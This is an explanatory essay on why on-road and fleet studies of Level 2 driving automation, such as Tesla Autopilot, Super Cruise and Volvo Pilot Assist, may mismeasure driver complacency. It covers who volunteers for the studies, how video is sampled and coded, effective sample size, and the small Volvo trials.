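# Methodological limits of on-road and fleet studies of partial driving automation

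## How field studies try to measure complacency

Partial driving automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead, with a steering function that keeps the car in its lane. When both are on, the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the industry's scale of driving automation, calls this combination Level 2. The scale runs from Level 0 (fully manual driving) to Level 5 (full automation). Tesla's Autopilot, Volvo's Pilot Assist, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Cadillac's Super Cruise are Level 2 systems.

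Drivers using Level 2 automation must still supervise it. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) quotes the 2016 edition of the SAE standard, which requires the driver at all times to do whatever part of the driving the system does not do, supervise the system, and intervene "as necessary to maintain safe operation of the vehicle". The driver also decides when to switch the system on and off. Russell and colleagues warned their participants that heavy rain, fog, glare, curves and faded lane markings could all stop the cars' automation from working properly. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) describes the driver's change of role as a shift from active controller to passive monitor.

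Complacency means supervising automation less than its reliability warrants. Merritt and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, list three elements on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some normative rate, and performs worse as a result. They report that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. This makes sense because a driver who checks a system that rarely errs almost always finds nothing wrong, while a phone or a conversation is more rewarding. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is consistent with this explanation. It found that complacency appeared when other tasks competed with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it.

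Field researchers cannot directly observe every part of complacency. The definition calls for a normative rate of monitoring, and the studies described below do not set one. Instead, the researchers record what drivers do with the automation on, compare it with driving without automation (the manual baseline), and treat extra inattention as a sign of complacency. But a driver whose car holds its lane reliably may have some attention to spare, so looking away more than in manual driving does not by itself prove that supervision has fallen too low.

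### Four kinds of field study

Most of the evidence comes from naturalistic driving studies, in which cameras and sensors record people's everyday driving with no researcher in the car. In an owner study, participants drive cars they bought themselves. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) analysed one such data set, from drivers around Washington, D.C.

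In a loaned-car study, volunteers drive the researchers' cars for some weeks instead of their own. Russell and colleagues at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran the largest one described here, for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller series of trials by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

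Some researchers lend drivers cars and tell them when they may use the automation. In Utah, Cooper and colleagues asked participants to leave it off on one randomly chosen working day a week. This makes the driving slightly less natural but gives the researchers a comparison day that the driver did not choose.

Fleet data are records that customers' cars send to the manufacturer, usually without video of the driver. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) used records of this type, but from Mercedes-Benz's internal test fleet, which employees also drive for leisure.

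| Kind of study | Example | Drivers and cars | Length | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety | 30 owners in their own cars | About a year each | November 2016 to June 2018 |
| Loaned-car | Russell and colleagues | 120 drivers; ten cars from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo, model years 2015 to 2017 | 4 weeks each | September 2016 to December 2017 |
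| Loaned-car | Reagan and colleagues | 29 drivers; two 2017 Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist | 4 weeks each | November 2016 to May 2019 |
| Loaned-car with instructed conditions | Cooper and colleagues | 30 drivers; Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan cars, model years 2017 to 2019 | 6 to 8 weeks each | Published 2023 |
| Fleet data | Ebel and colleagues | More than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars | 2,755 separate trips | October 2021 to January 2022 |

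### From camera to percentage

In the NHTSA study, cameras in each car filmed the road ahead, the view behind, the driver's face, the hands and lap, and the footwell. Another camera filmed the instrument cluster, and software read its icons to determine whether the automation was on. The car's own network supplied data on speed, braking and lane position.

There is too much footage to watch in full, so Russell and colleagues sampled epochs, short stretches of recording that coders examine closely. Each lasted 15 seconds, 10 before a randomly chosen moment and 5 after it. The researchers aimed for up to twelve epochs per driver in each of three states: both functions on, one on, and neither on although both were available. They counted the functions as available when the car was travelling faster than 40 mph on a road with visible lane markings. The sample included 1,295 epochs with both functions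 on and 1,052 with neither. The epochs with both on total about 5.4 hours of video, drawn from 70,384 miles of driving in that state, which would take more than a thousand hours at highway speed.

Trained coders then reviewed each epoch at 15 frames per second. They recorded where the driver looked and any secondary task, meaning any activity other than driving. Looks at the windshield, mirrors and side windows counted as on-road. Looks at the instrument panel, centre console, a phone or a passenger, or over the shoulder, counted as off-road.

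In the last step, counting, Russell and colleagues found that drivers were doing a secondary task, something besides driving, in fewer epochs with both functions on (about 60 per cent) than with neither on (66 per cent). Within the epochs that contained a secondary task, however, drivers' eyes were off the road slightly more with both functions on (13.2 per cent of the time) than with neither on (11.7 per cent). Neither difference was statistically significant in models that allowed for weather, traffic, type of road, age, gender and car, though the difference in secondary tasks came very close (p = 0.0506, against the usual threshold of 0.05).

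Other teams divided their recordings differently. Reagan and colleagues reduced their video to one data point per second and reported the share of driving time in which a behaviour occurred. Cooper and colleagues marked the start and end of every behaviour across whole interstate commutes, 297 hours in all. Ebel and colleagues had no video to code in the Mercedes-Benz data. A camera behind the steering wheel assigned the driver's gaze to zones of the cabin, and the team grouped touches on the central screen into sequences, starting a new one after any pause longer than 10 seconds. They kept 10,139 of 30,158 sequences after discarding those with passengers, lost eye tracking, a stationary car or a change of automation level. Only 714 of the remaining sequences came from Level 2 driving.

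These percentages cannot be compared directly, because longer epochs give higher figures for the same behaviour. A three-second reach for a drink makes a whole 15-second epoch count as "with a secondary task", whereas it adds only three seconds to a second-by-second count. Russell and colleagues caution that an earlier large American study had used 6-second epochs. Comparing automated with manual driving within one study is safer than comparing levels between studies.

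Many authors also report odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. If drivers do something besides driving in half of all manual epochs, the odds are 1. A 50 per cent increase raises the odds to 1.5, which corresponds to 60 per cent of epochs, a rise of ten percentage points.

### What the studies disagree about

In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysis, drivers who owned their cars had 50 per cent higher odds of doing any secondary task with automation on, and 80 per cent higher odds of doing a visual or manual one. Drivers of the Mercedes-Benz test cars also took 20 per cent longer glances at the touchscreen with automation on. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues, in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, found that drivers did secondary tasks more often, and for more of the time, with Level 2 active. But Russell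 and colleagues found no significant difference among their 120 drivers of loaned cars. The AAA Foundation analysis also included 120 drivers of loaned cars, and found that they took up secondary tasks more often in manual driving.

The two groups of 120 match in number, region and dates, so they should count as one body of evidence. There is less recent evidence. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025), which uses Mercedes-Benz test-fleet data from February 2022 to February 2023, also shows longer in-car glances with lane centring on. A larger American analysis was under way in 2025. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a plan to study more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each, and says that earlier research dealt largely with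 the first versions of these systems.

None of these differences is in how often drivers crash. A driver who reads a message while the car holds its lane is supervising badly but usually doesn't crash. A crash requires the lapse to coincide with something the car cannot handle, which is rare. In 216,585 miles of driving, Russell and colleagues recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. They counted 0.18 of these events per 1,000 miles with both functions on and 0.16 with neither on above 40 mph, and found no statistical relationship between automation and the rate.

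Measures of behaviour and counts of crashes and near-crashes can even suggest opposite conclusions. In the 2019 AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysis, owners took up more secondary tasks with automation on, yet their rate of crashes and near-crashes did not differ significantly once the analysts allowed for exposure. Drivers of loaned cars did not take up more tasks, but their rate was significantly higher with automation on. That second result is based on 54 events and conflicts with what Russell and colleagues found in apparently the same group of drivers, which suggests that such small counts are weak evidence. Inattention still matters for safety. Reagan and colleagues cite federal investigations in which it played a major part in several fatal crashes of cars with partial automation. But a study of 30 or even 120 drivers records too few crashes to measure the link between inattention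 and crashes, and these studies mostly measure behaviour.

### The quantity wanted, and the direction of an error

The useful quantity is the change in inattention that automation causes among the people who use it, on the roads where they use it. For each stretch of road driven with automation on, this is the difference between how much the driver looked away and how much the same driver would have looked away there, in the same traffic, with automation off. The overall effect is the average of these differences across all such stretches. A camera can record only how much the driver did look away, so researchers have to use other driving to estimate how much the driver would have looked away without automation.

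A study can mismeasure complacency if its drivers respond to automation differently from the people who ordinarily use it. It can also do so if the manual driving it uses for comparison differs from the automated driving in more than the automation, or if the coded behaviour is a poor record of what the driver was paying attention to.

Each of these errors biases the result either upward, making complacency look larger than it is, or downward, making it look smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver looks away 20 per cent of the time on quiet stretches with automation on, and would have looked away 17 per cent of the time there without it. On the busier stretches that she chooses to drive herself, she looks away 12 per cent of the time. The effect of the automation is 3 percentage points, but a study that compares her automated driving with her manual driving would put it at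 8, because the difference in traffic adds 5.

Measurement error can also make the difference between driving with and without automation look smaller than it is. If drivers actually spent 30 per cent of the time looking away with automation and 20 per cent without, and coders missed a quarter of that time in both conditions, they would record 22.5 and 15 per cent. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 7.5, although the ratio between the two shares would stay the same. With few drivers, chance may also make a result too high or too low, and the researchers cannot tell which.

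The direction of a bias affects how a finding should be interpreted. If a study tends to underestimate how much more drivers look away when using automation, the true increase is probably larger than the one it reports. A finding of no difference in such a study does not show that complacency is absent.

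## Who takes part: owners, volunteers and screened drivers

Automation may change some drivers' habits much more than others', so the average effect in a study depends on who takes part. Three filters separate study participants from the people who use partial automation every day. First, participants had to buy the car, and when most of these studies ran, the automation came mainly on expensive cars, often in an optional package. Second, they had to volunteer to drive for weeks or months with a camera pointed at their face. Third, researchers rejected some volunteers, usually because of their driving record.

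Studying people who chose to buy their cars does not always bias the result, because the aim is to measure the effect among people who use the automation, and most of them chose the car. A study of Tesla drivers in 2016 should include people who bought Teslas in 2016. The error comes from applying its result to people who bought a different car, or bought one ten years later. Loaned-car studies have the opposite problem, since they give the automation to people who might never have paid for it.

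### When an unusual sample gives a wrong answer

Suppose that automation raises the share of time drivers spend looking away from the road by 2 percentage points in enthusiasts and by 8 points in everybody else. Enthusiasts make up 20 per cent of users but 80 per cent of the volunteers in a study. The true average increase across users is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 points. The study's estimate is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8, or 3.2 points, less than half the true figure. If the effects are reversed, with 8 points for enthusiasts and 2 for everybody else, the study's estimate is 6.8 points and the true average is 3.2.

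In general, the error equals the enthusiasts' share of the sample minus their share of users, multiplied by the effect in enthusiasts minus the effect in others. In the first case, that is 0.6 × (−6), or −3.6 points. The error is zero if either difference is zero, so even a sample made up almost entirely of enthusiasts causes no error if they respond to automation as other people do.

The formula also shows that a sample of careful drivers need not bias the result. A cautious driver who looks away 5 per cent of the time in manual driving and 10 per cent with automation contributes the same 5-point increase to the average as a careless one who goes from 25 to 30. Choosing drivers with clean records probably lowers how much the sample looks away, but it is harder to tell whether it also changes their response to automation.

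Researchers can correct for an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups of drivers, as long as the sample includes some drivers from each group. They also need to know each group's share of the user population, which is feasible for age and sex but very hard for enthusiasm.

### Owners who volunteer

The best-known owner study comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes 122 drivers and a fleet of 29 vehicles, 23 of them Teslas. The team found participants through flyers, social networks, online forums, referrals and word of mouth. Owners had to let the team install recording equipment, put labels on the windows to warn anyone who had not consented to filming, and make the car available for maintenance and data retrieval. The team paid them for their time, but this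 is still a lot to ask, and people who like the technology are probably more willing to do it.

The early recruits were a narrow group. *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, by Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, reports a survey of the first Tesla owners to enrol, all from greater Boston. Of the 13 who completed the questionnaire, 12 were men. Their ages ranged from 21 to 75 and averaged 46.5.

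In 2019 Fridman's group published *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, which became the most widely quoted evidence against complacency. The drivers covered 34.8 per cent of their miles on Autopilot. Rei, in *MIT Study*, a post on the news site Slashdot, gives their total mileage as 323,384. The researchers examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and classed 8,729 as "tricky situations", challenging ones that required the driver to act. Several people annotated each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time. They judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in every case. Rei, who gives a slightly lower count of situations, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6 per cent of them and responded promptly in another 4.5 per cent.

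The perfect score partly reflects what the team chose to annotate. They examined only moments when Autopilot switched off, usually because the driver took over. The analysis would therefore not include a driver who never noticed a hazard but came to no harm while Autopilot stayed on. It also had no manual driving for comparison.

Fridman's group limited its claim to "drivers in this dataset". According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, the researchers warned that Tesla owners were "tech savvy", that the sample lacked high-risk groups such as teenage drivers, and that problems might appear over longer periods. They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have kept its drivers alert. If so, the result would not apply to a more reliable system.

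Edward Niedermeyer argues in The Drive that recruiting on forums such as Tesla Motors Club brings in fans and shareholders, who would "perform" safe driving for a study that might vindicate the company. He discloses a history of friction with Fridman and offers no data on how forum recruits drive. The effect he describes is still plausible, and it would lead a study to understate complacency.

Other evidence from the same project suggests that these owners were not unusually cautious. Seven of the 13 whom Seppelt and colleagues surveyed said they used Autopilot in rain or snow, which the owner's manual says can harm its performance, and only six had learned about the system from the manual. A later group of MIT researchers used the project's data to study where drivers looked around the time Autopilot disengaged, and Electrek reported that they found a noticeable drop in attention with Autopilot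 on. The owners' enthusiasm may have made that drop smaller than it would be in other drivers, but it was still detectable, so the reassuring 2019 result is probably due more to what the study measured than to who took part.

For *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018) filmed 16 Tesla owners, 14 of them men, for three consecutive days. They selected dedicated users who switched Autopilot on daily. The drivers' glances away from the road were broadly similar to those of manual drivers tuning a radio, though much more variable. Some drivers kept their hands on the wheel most of the time and others kept them off, but this was unrelated to where they looked.

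Sixteen daily users cannot represent Tesla owners, but they may be more representative of the miles driven on Autopilot. Someone who uses the automation every day contributes far more automated driving than someone who tries it once a month, and so should count for more in an average over all automated driving. A study of the typical owner should weight all owners equally, and for that purpose a sample of daily users is badly skewed.

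Tesla screened the early users of Full Self-Driving Beta, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. It released the software to a small group of customers in October 2020, and from autumn 2021 it admitted others according to a Safety Score calculated from their driving data. The score fell with hard braking, close following and forced Autopilot disengagements, which happen when a driver ignores repeated warnings to pay attention. Tesla was therefore partly screening out complacent drivers until it opened the Beta to all North American buyers in November 2022. Studies of the earlier users are likely to understate complacency among later ones.

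Owners of different brands also differ in age and sex. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, roughly 200 for each. Fifty-three per cent of Super Cruise users, 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Most Super Cruise owners were men, and most were over 50. Autopilot owners were also mostly men, but a quarter were under 35. ProPILOT Assist owners included about as many women as men, and their ages were more evenly spread.

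The survey cannot show how much of the gap comes from the buyers and how much from the products. The institute suspects that design and marketing contributed, since Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and its advertisements emphasized this. Either way, results from Autopilot owners, who dominate the early owner studies, are a poor guide to people driving a Nissan. The survey is also evidence against the idea that experienced enthusiasts know the limits of their cars. Dikmen found something similar in a survey of Tesla drivers, who were early adopters and had high trust even though automation failures were common.

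### Screened drivers in borrowed cars

A study that lends cars to its participants can include people who haven't bought a car with partial automation, but it screens drivers before accepting them. Russell and colleagues recruited volunteers through email lists, flyers and a database of people who had already offered to take part in studies. Volunteers needed a valid licence, with no suspension in the past seven years. The researchers rejected anyone who, in the past three years, had more than two convictions for driving violations or an at-fault crash that injured someone. They then checked the volunteers' driving histories with the university's human resources department.

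Virginia Tech had leased the ten cars, which made them state vehicles, so participants had to meet the same standard as state employees. The team also screened drivers to avoid damage that might delay the project. For the cars MIT lent out, Fridman and colleagues similarly required a criminal record check and a review of the volunteer's driving record.

Screening rules that exclude people with several recent violations probably leave a safer group than drivers in general. The excluded people may also be the most inclined to text while the car steers. If they are, excluding them makes complacency look smaller than it is, which weakens Russell and colleagues' main finding that secondary tasks did not become more common with automation on.

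Other entry rules could have had different effects. Participants had to drive at least 60 miles every weekday and own a smartphone with Bluetooth, and 84 per cent already paired their phones with their own cars. They were also paid more if they drove over 1,200 miles in the four weeks. These long-distance commuters with phones may have been busy with other things whether or not the automation was on. They were all aged 25 to 54, so the study left out the youngest and oldest drivers. Russell and colleagues measured attitudes to risky driving, but used the scores to spread risk-takers evenly across the cars.

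Most participants had little or no experience of driving automation. About 31 per cent had driven a car that controlled its own speed and following distance, and 29 per cent had driven one with some kind of steering support. Their inexperience showed in how they responded to warnings. The researchers sampled 449 alerts to take over the steering. The driver's hands were off the wheel in 118 of them, and the average reaction in those cases took 0.94 seconds. Some drivers took much longer or did nothing, but the video showed that they were testing the system on purpose, often while explaining it to a passenger. A coder who recorded only hand position and reaction time would have mistaken their curiosity for complacency.

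### Owners against newcomers

The 2019 analysis by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety comes closest to a direct test of how much the choice of participants matters. Naomi Dunn and two colleagues at Virginia Tech compared owners with newcomers, using the same coding dictionary and coder training for both groups. The newcomers were the 120 drivers in Russell and colleagues' data set.

| | Owners | Newcomers in loaned cars |
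|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 30, of whom 22 were men; ages 25 to 77 | 120, half of them men; ages 25 to 54 |
| Cars | 12 Teslas and 18 cars of other makes | Two each from Audi, Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, Tesla and Volvo |
| Time filmed | About a year | Four weeks |
| Length of epoch | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Epochs with a secondary task, automation off | 47% | 69% |
| Epochs with a secondary task, automation on | 58% | 60% |
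| Odds of a secondary task, on compared with off | 1.54 times (95% interval 1.03 to 2.30) | 0.72 times (0.61 to 0.86) |
| Average time looking off the road per epoch, off and on | 1.29 and 2.02 seconds | 2.70 and 2.51 seconds |

Owners did secondary tasks more often with the automation on and newcomers less often, and neither interval includes 1, the value for no difference. Russell and colleagues, analysing the same newcomers, found no relation between secondary tasks and use of the automation. With the automation on, the two groups are similar, at 58 and 60 per cent of epochs. They differ more in manual driving, where newcomers did a secondary task in 69 per cent of epochs and owners in 47 per cent. Longer epochs inflate the newcomers' figures, so the levels should not be compared too closely. But any explanation of the disagreement has to account for the groups' behaviour in manual driving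 as well as their trust in the automation.

Dunn and her colleagues favour experience as the explanation. They propose that drivers pass through three phases. In a novelty phase, drivers test the automation and do not fully trust it. In a post-novelty phase, they have a working idea of what it can do and may begin to rely on it too much. In an experienced phase, they use it often, and having too little to do may make them inattentive or drowsy. If they are right, a study that lends drivers a car for four weeks would cover only the novelty phase and miss most of the complacency that develops later. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded similarly to *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*. The Drive quotes him as saying that serious accidents almost always involve experienced users. But experienced users also drive most of the automated miles, so they would have most of the crashes even if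 experience made no difference.

The researchers devised the phases to fit these results, so the same results cannot be used to test the phases, and some details fit badly. The model places drowsiness in the experienced phase, but newcomers showed it in 5.4 per cent of epochs with automation on, while owners showed signs of it in only 0.6 per cent of trips. In the model, newcomers also lack trust. Russell and colleagues collected trust ratings from these same drivers during their four weeks and concluded that they generally trusted the systems and felt comfortable with them. Trust in the steering changed little over the month, while trust in the speed control rose.

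A comparison among the 30 owners bears more directly on experience. Five had owned their cars for less than three months when they enrolled. When Dunn and colleagues left these five out, the odds of a visual or manual task with automation on rose from 1.8 to 2 times the odds with it off. The experience theory predicts such a rise, but this one is small and comes from excluding very few drivers.

Summarizing research in Utah, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) reports that drivers took up more secondary tasks as they got used to the cars, whether or not the automation was on. The Foundation suggests that they may simply have become more comfortable doing other things in those vehicles. If familiarity raises the rate of secondary tasks equally with automation on and off, it cannot explain why automation made a difference to owners but not to newcomers.

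Klauer and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of naturalistic data: one from drivers without Level 2 experience, two from experienced drivers, and one from drivers of cars without such automation. They found that secondary tasks increased overall with automation on, and that drivers without experience took longer over tasks on the centre console and instrument panel. The unfamiliar car could explain the longer times as much as the automation does, since someone driving a borrowed Audi has to search for the temperature control. Such searching also increases the time newcomers spend looking away in manual driving, which can mask an effect of automation.

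The cars also differed. Several of the owners' cars had only a reactive steering aid, which nudges the car back when it drifts over a lane marking, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety analysis acknowledges that this does not qualify as Level 2. Owners of the Teslas, which steer continuously, showed no particular difference in secondary tasks between automation on and off, although one would expect them to show the largest increase. However, 9.3 per cent of their glances at things unrelated to driving lasted more than two seconds with the automation on, against 6.7 per cent in the whole owner sample. A more capable car may therefore encourage longer looks without encouraging more tasks, but 12 Tesla owners are too few to establish this.

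The owners' cars also unintentionally affected who stayed in the study. The researchers recruited 50 owners but could keep only 30, because in the other cars software could not reliably read the dashboard icons that showed whether the automation was on. Dunn and her colleagues also matched automated and manual epochs by driver, time and speed for the owners but not for the newcomers, and gave formal training only to the newcomers.

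Ownership, experience, type of car, sampling and training all changed together, so the analysis cannot show which of them reversed the result. Experience is a plausible cause, but later accounts have treated it as more than a possibility. Dunn and colleagues published a journal version in 2021, which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute summarises as showing that "experience results in overtrust and overreliance". *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, the journal article on the IIHS survey, cites the 2021 paper among studies showing that familiar users use automation to help them do other things. A better test would follow drivers from the day they collect a new car through their first year or two, so that experience changed while the driver and the car stayed the same.

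### Which way the error runs

Loaned-car studies probably underestimate complacency. Researchers exclude people with poor driving records, the loan ends before long-term habits can form, and unfamiliar controls make drivers look away for longer during manual driving. None of this is certain, and the requirement that participants have long commutes and smartphones complicates it. Still, a finding of no difference among screened newcomers is weak evidence about people who have owned their cars for years.

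The direction of the selection bias is harder to determine in owner studies. Volunteers may know the technology well, want it to look good, or have little to hide from a camera, any of which would make complacency look smaller. But enthusiasts may also have paid for the automation because they wanted to do less of the driving, and surveys suggest that early adopters trust the systems a good deal and do not understand their limits well. If so, the early owner studies exaggerate how much an ordinary user's attention would fall. Regular users of all three systems in the IIHS survey said they were more likely to eat or text with automation on, so enthusiasm seems unlikely to protect people from complacency. It is less clear whether less enthusiastic users would show a smaller drop in attention.

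The people who use partial automation have changed since most of this evidence was collected. *VTTI L2 Naturalistic Driving Study*, a Virginia Tech report, notes that driver assistance has spread beyond luxury cars to a much broader group of drivers. Someone who buys an ordinary family car today may get automated steering without having looked for it. Such a driver may trust and use it less than a Tesla enthusiast did in 2016, but may also know less about where it fails. The early studies include too few such drivers to show which tendency is stronger.

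Newer projects are filming owners. In Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Daisy Research Study*, sponsored by NHTSA, researchers are recruiting owners around Washington, Denver and Seattle for an initial six months. Eligible cars include the Honda CR-V, Kia Sportage, Subaru Outback and Toyota Corolla Cross, from 2023 or later. Fincannon and Weaver's *Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems* lists representativeness among the aims of NHTSA's data collection. Including a wider range of cars will reduce the bias that comes from who buys them. The sample will still be limited to people who volunteer to have their faces filmed in return for up to $1,100. Tesla owners qualify only if they have a Model 3 with Full Self-Driving.

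## Few drivers, few cars and software that changes

Field studies of partial automation usually involve few people, because someone has to fit cameras to every car and code the video by hand. For *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer filmed 14 people who borrowed a Cadillac with Super Cruise in 2018 and 2019. For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) filmed 14 who borrowed a Tesla with Autopilot. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) reported on the first ten drivers in the Volvo trials run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT, which eventually included 29 people.

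| Researchers | Drivers | Cars | Time per driver | Driving with both functions on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and colleagues | 120 | Ten, two of each of five models | 4 weeks | 70,384 miles |
| Cooper and colleagues | 30 | Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan models | 6 to 8 weeks | Part of 297 coded hours |
| Reagan and colleagues, all Volvo trials | 29 | Two Volvo S90s | 4 weeks | 31.5 coded hours |
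| Mueller and colleagues | 14 | Tesla Model 3s | A month | 12,161 miles |
| Gershon and colleagues | 14 | Cadillac CT6s | A month | 5,514 miles |

### Thousands of epochs from ten people

A camera that runs for a month records many epochs from each driver. Reagan and colleagues had about half a million data points from the Volvo trials, one for each second of 138.8 hours, but they came from only 29 people. A driver who eats breakfast at the wheel one day will probably do it again the next, so the hundredth epoch from one driver adds little to the first ninety-nine. One news outlet confused observations with drivers when it reported an MIT analysis of 290 Autopilot disengagements as a study of 290 subjects.

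Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of epochs from entirely different people that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of drivers, m is the number of epochs from each, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two epochs from the same driver. This correlation is 0 if epochs from the same driver are no more alike than epochs from different drivers, and 1 if each driver always behaves the same way.

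If a study samples 100 epochs from each of 10 drivers, and epochs from the same driver have a correlation of 0.3 (a value chosen for illustration), the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 33. If drivers look away 20 per cent of the time, the 95 per cent margin of error for that estimate is about 14 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 for 1,000 independent epochs.

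Filming each driver for longer hardly increases the effective sample size, because it can never exceed n/ρ. Even with 10,000 epochs from each driver, it is still only 33. Adding drivers increases it much more. 100 drivers with 10 epochs each also give 1,000 epochs, but the effective sample size is 270. Russell and colleagues coded 1,295 epochs with both functions on, about 11 per driver. By the same calculation, these epochs have an effective sample size of about 330.

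The formula applies when every driver contributes equally, which rarely happens. Gershon and colleagues recorded 265 occasions when Super Cruise switched itself off, but the number per driver ranged from 0 to 52, so one driver supplied about a fifth of them. With a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size would have been about 42 if the drivers had contributed equally, but their unequal shares reduce it to about 25.

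Comparing the same people with and without automation is more precise than estimating an average level. A driver who always eats at the wheel does so in both conditions, so the habit cancels out. But drivers also differ in how they respond to automation, and more video of the same drivers does not remove this variation. Suppose automation raises the time spent looking away by 5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between drivers. Even if researchers measured each driver's response perfectly, a 95 per cent interval from ten drivers would extend about 7 points on either side of their average and would often include zero.

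The Reagan, Russell and Mueller studies all used statistical models that allow for repeated observations of the same driver. This avoids the worst mistake, treating every second of video as a new driver. However, the method used in the Volvo trials works best with many drivers, and with ten it tends to produce confidence intervals that are too narrow.

### The Volvo trials

The first ten Volvo drivers took part between November 2016 and June 2017. Reagan and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the longer these drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel. The finding supported the idea that complacency develops as people get used to automation.

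In 2024 Reagan and colleagues reanalysed data from these ten drivers as group A and added two more groups. They measured visual-manual activity, which includes handling a phone, operating the car's controls, eating, grooming and reaching for things. They counted it only on limited-access roads at speeds above 25 mph.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
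| Data from | November 2016 to June 2017 | June 2017 to March 2018 | July 2018 to May 2019 |
| Visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% of the time | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Visual-manual activity in manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
| Visual-manual activity in manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
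| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, activity with Pilot Assist more than tripled between the first and second halves of the month, but the later figures come from very little driving. Group A's figure is 18.8 per cent of one hour, or about 11 minutes of activity among ten people, and group B's is 24.7 per cent of 0.6 hours, or about 9 minutes.

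Nearly all of the 9 minutes of activity in group B's later weeks consisted of eating, grooming and similar tasks. These episodes averaged 22 seconds, so there were only about two dozen of them. Their standard deviation was 59 seconds, so at least one was very long. A single five-minute meal and a couple of dozen ten-second episodes would give roughly these figures, and in that case one driver's meal would account for more than half of the activity.

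The confidence intervals reflect some of this uncertainty. The widest is for the change in group A's phone handling with Pilot Assist over the month. The estimated odds ratio is 6.6, but the interval runs from 0.04 to 1,065, so the data are compatible with anything from a 96% fall in the odds of phone handling to a thousandfold rise.

One of the nine drivers in group C accounted for 87 per cent of the group's hands-free time with adaptive cruise control in the second half of the month. This driver sometimes steered with a leg during manual driving or with adaptive cruise control alone, for more than 20 seconds at a time and at over 55 mph. Anyone reading only the group figure might have concluded that drivers were growing complacent about cruise control, when the figure mostly reflects one person's unusual way of steering.

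A simple check is to repeat an analysis once for each driver, leaving out a different one each time. If the result changes greatly when one person is left out, it reflects that person more than drivers in general. Larger studies need similar checks. Russell and colleagues at first found that, as the weeks went by, drivers put their hands back on the wheel faster after an alert to take over the steering. The trend was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it came from four alerts in the first week, when four drivers were deliberately testing the system. Without those alerts, the trend was no longer significant (p = 0.65).

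Uneven use also affects totals. CarSifu's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* reports that the 29 Volvo drivers were distracted 30 per cent of the time with Pilot Assist on. Pooling all the hours in the table gives a similar 28.5 per cent, but the nine drivers in group C supplied 82 per cent of those hours. Over the whole month, drivers in groups A and B were each distracted about 11 per cent of the time, and those in group C 32 per cent. Weighting the groups by their number of drivers lowers the overall figure to about 17 per cent.

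Either weighting can be right, depending on whether the question is about automated driving or typical users. But the average weighted by hours is hardly more reliable than an average of nine drivers, even though it includes 29.

### Two updates, new training and new recruits

The comparison of three groups in Reagan and colleagues' study was unplanned. A Volvo dealership updated the software in both cars during routine maintenance in June 2017 and July 2018, without a request from the researchers. The researchers then grouped the drivers by the software version they had used. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both.

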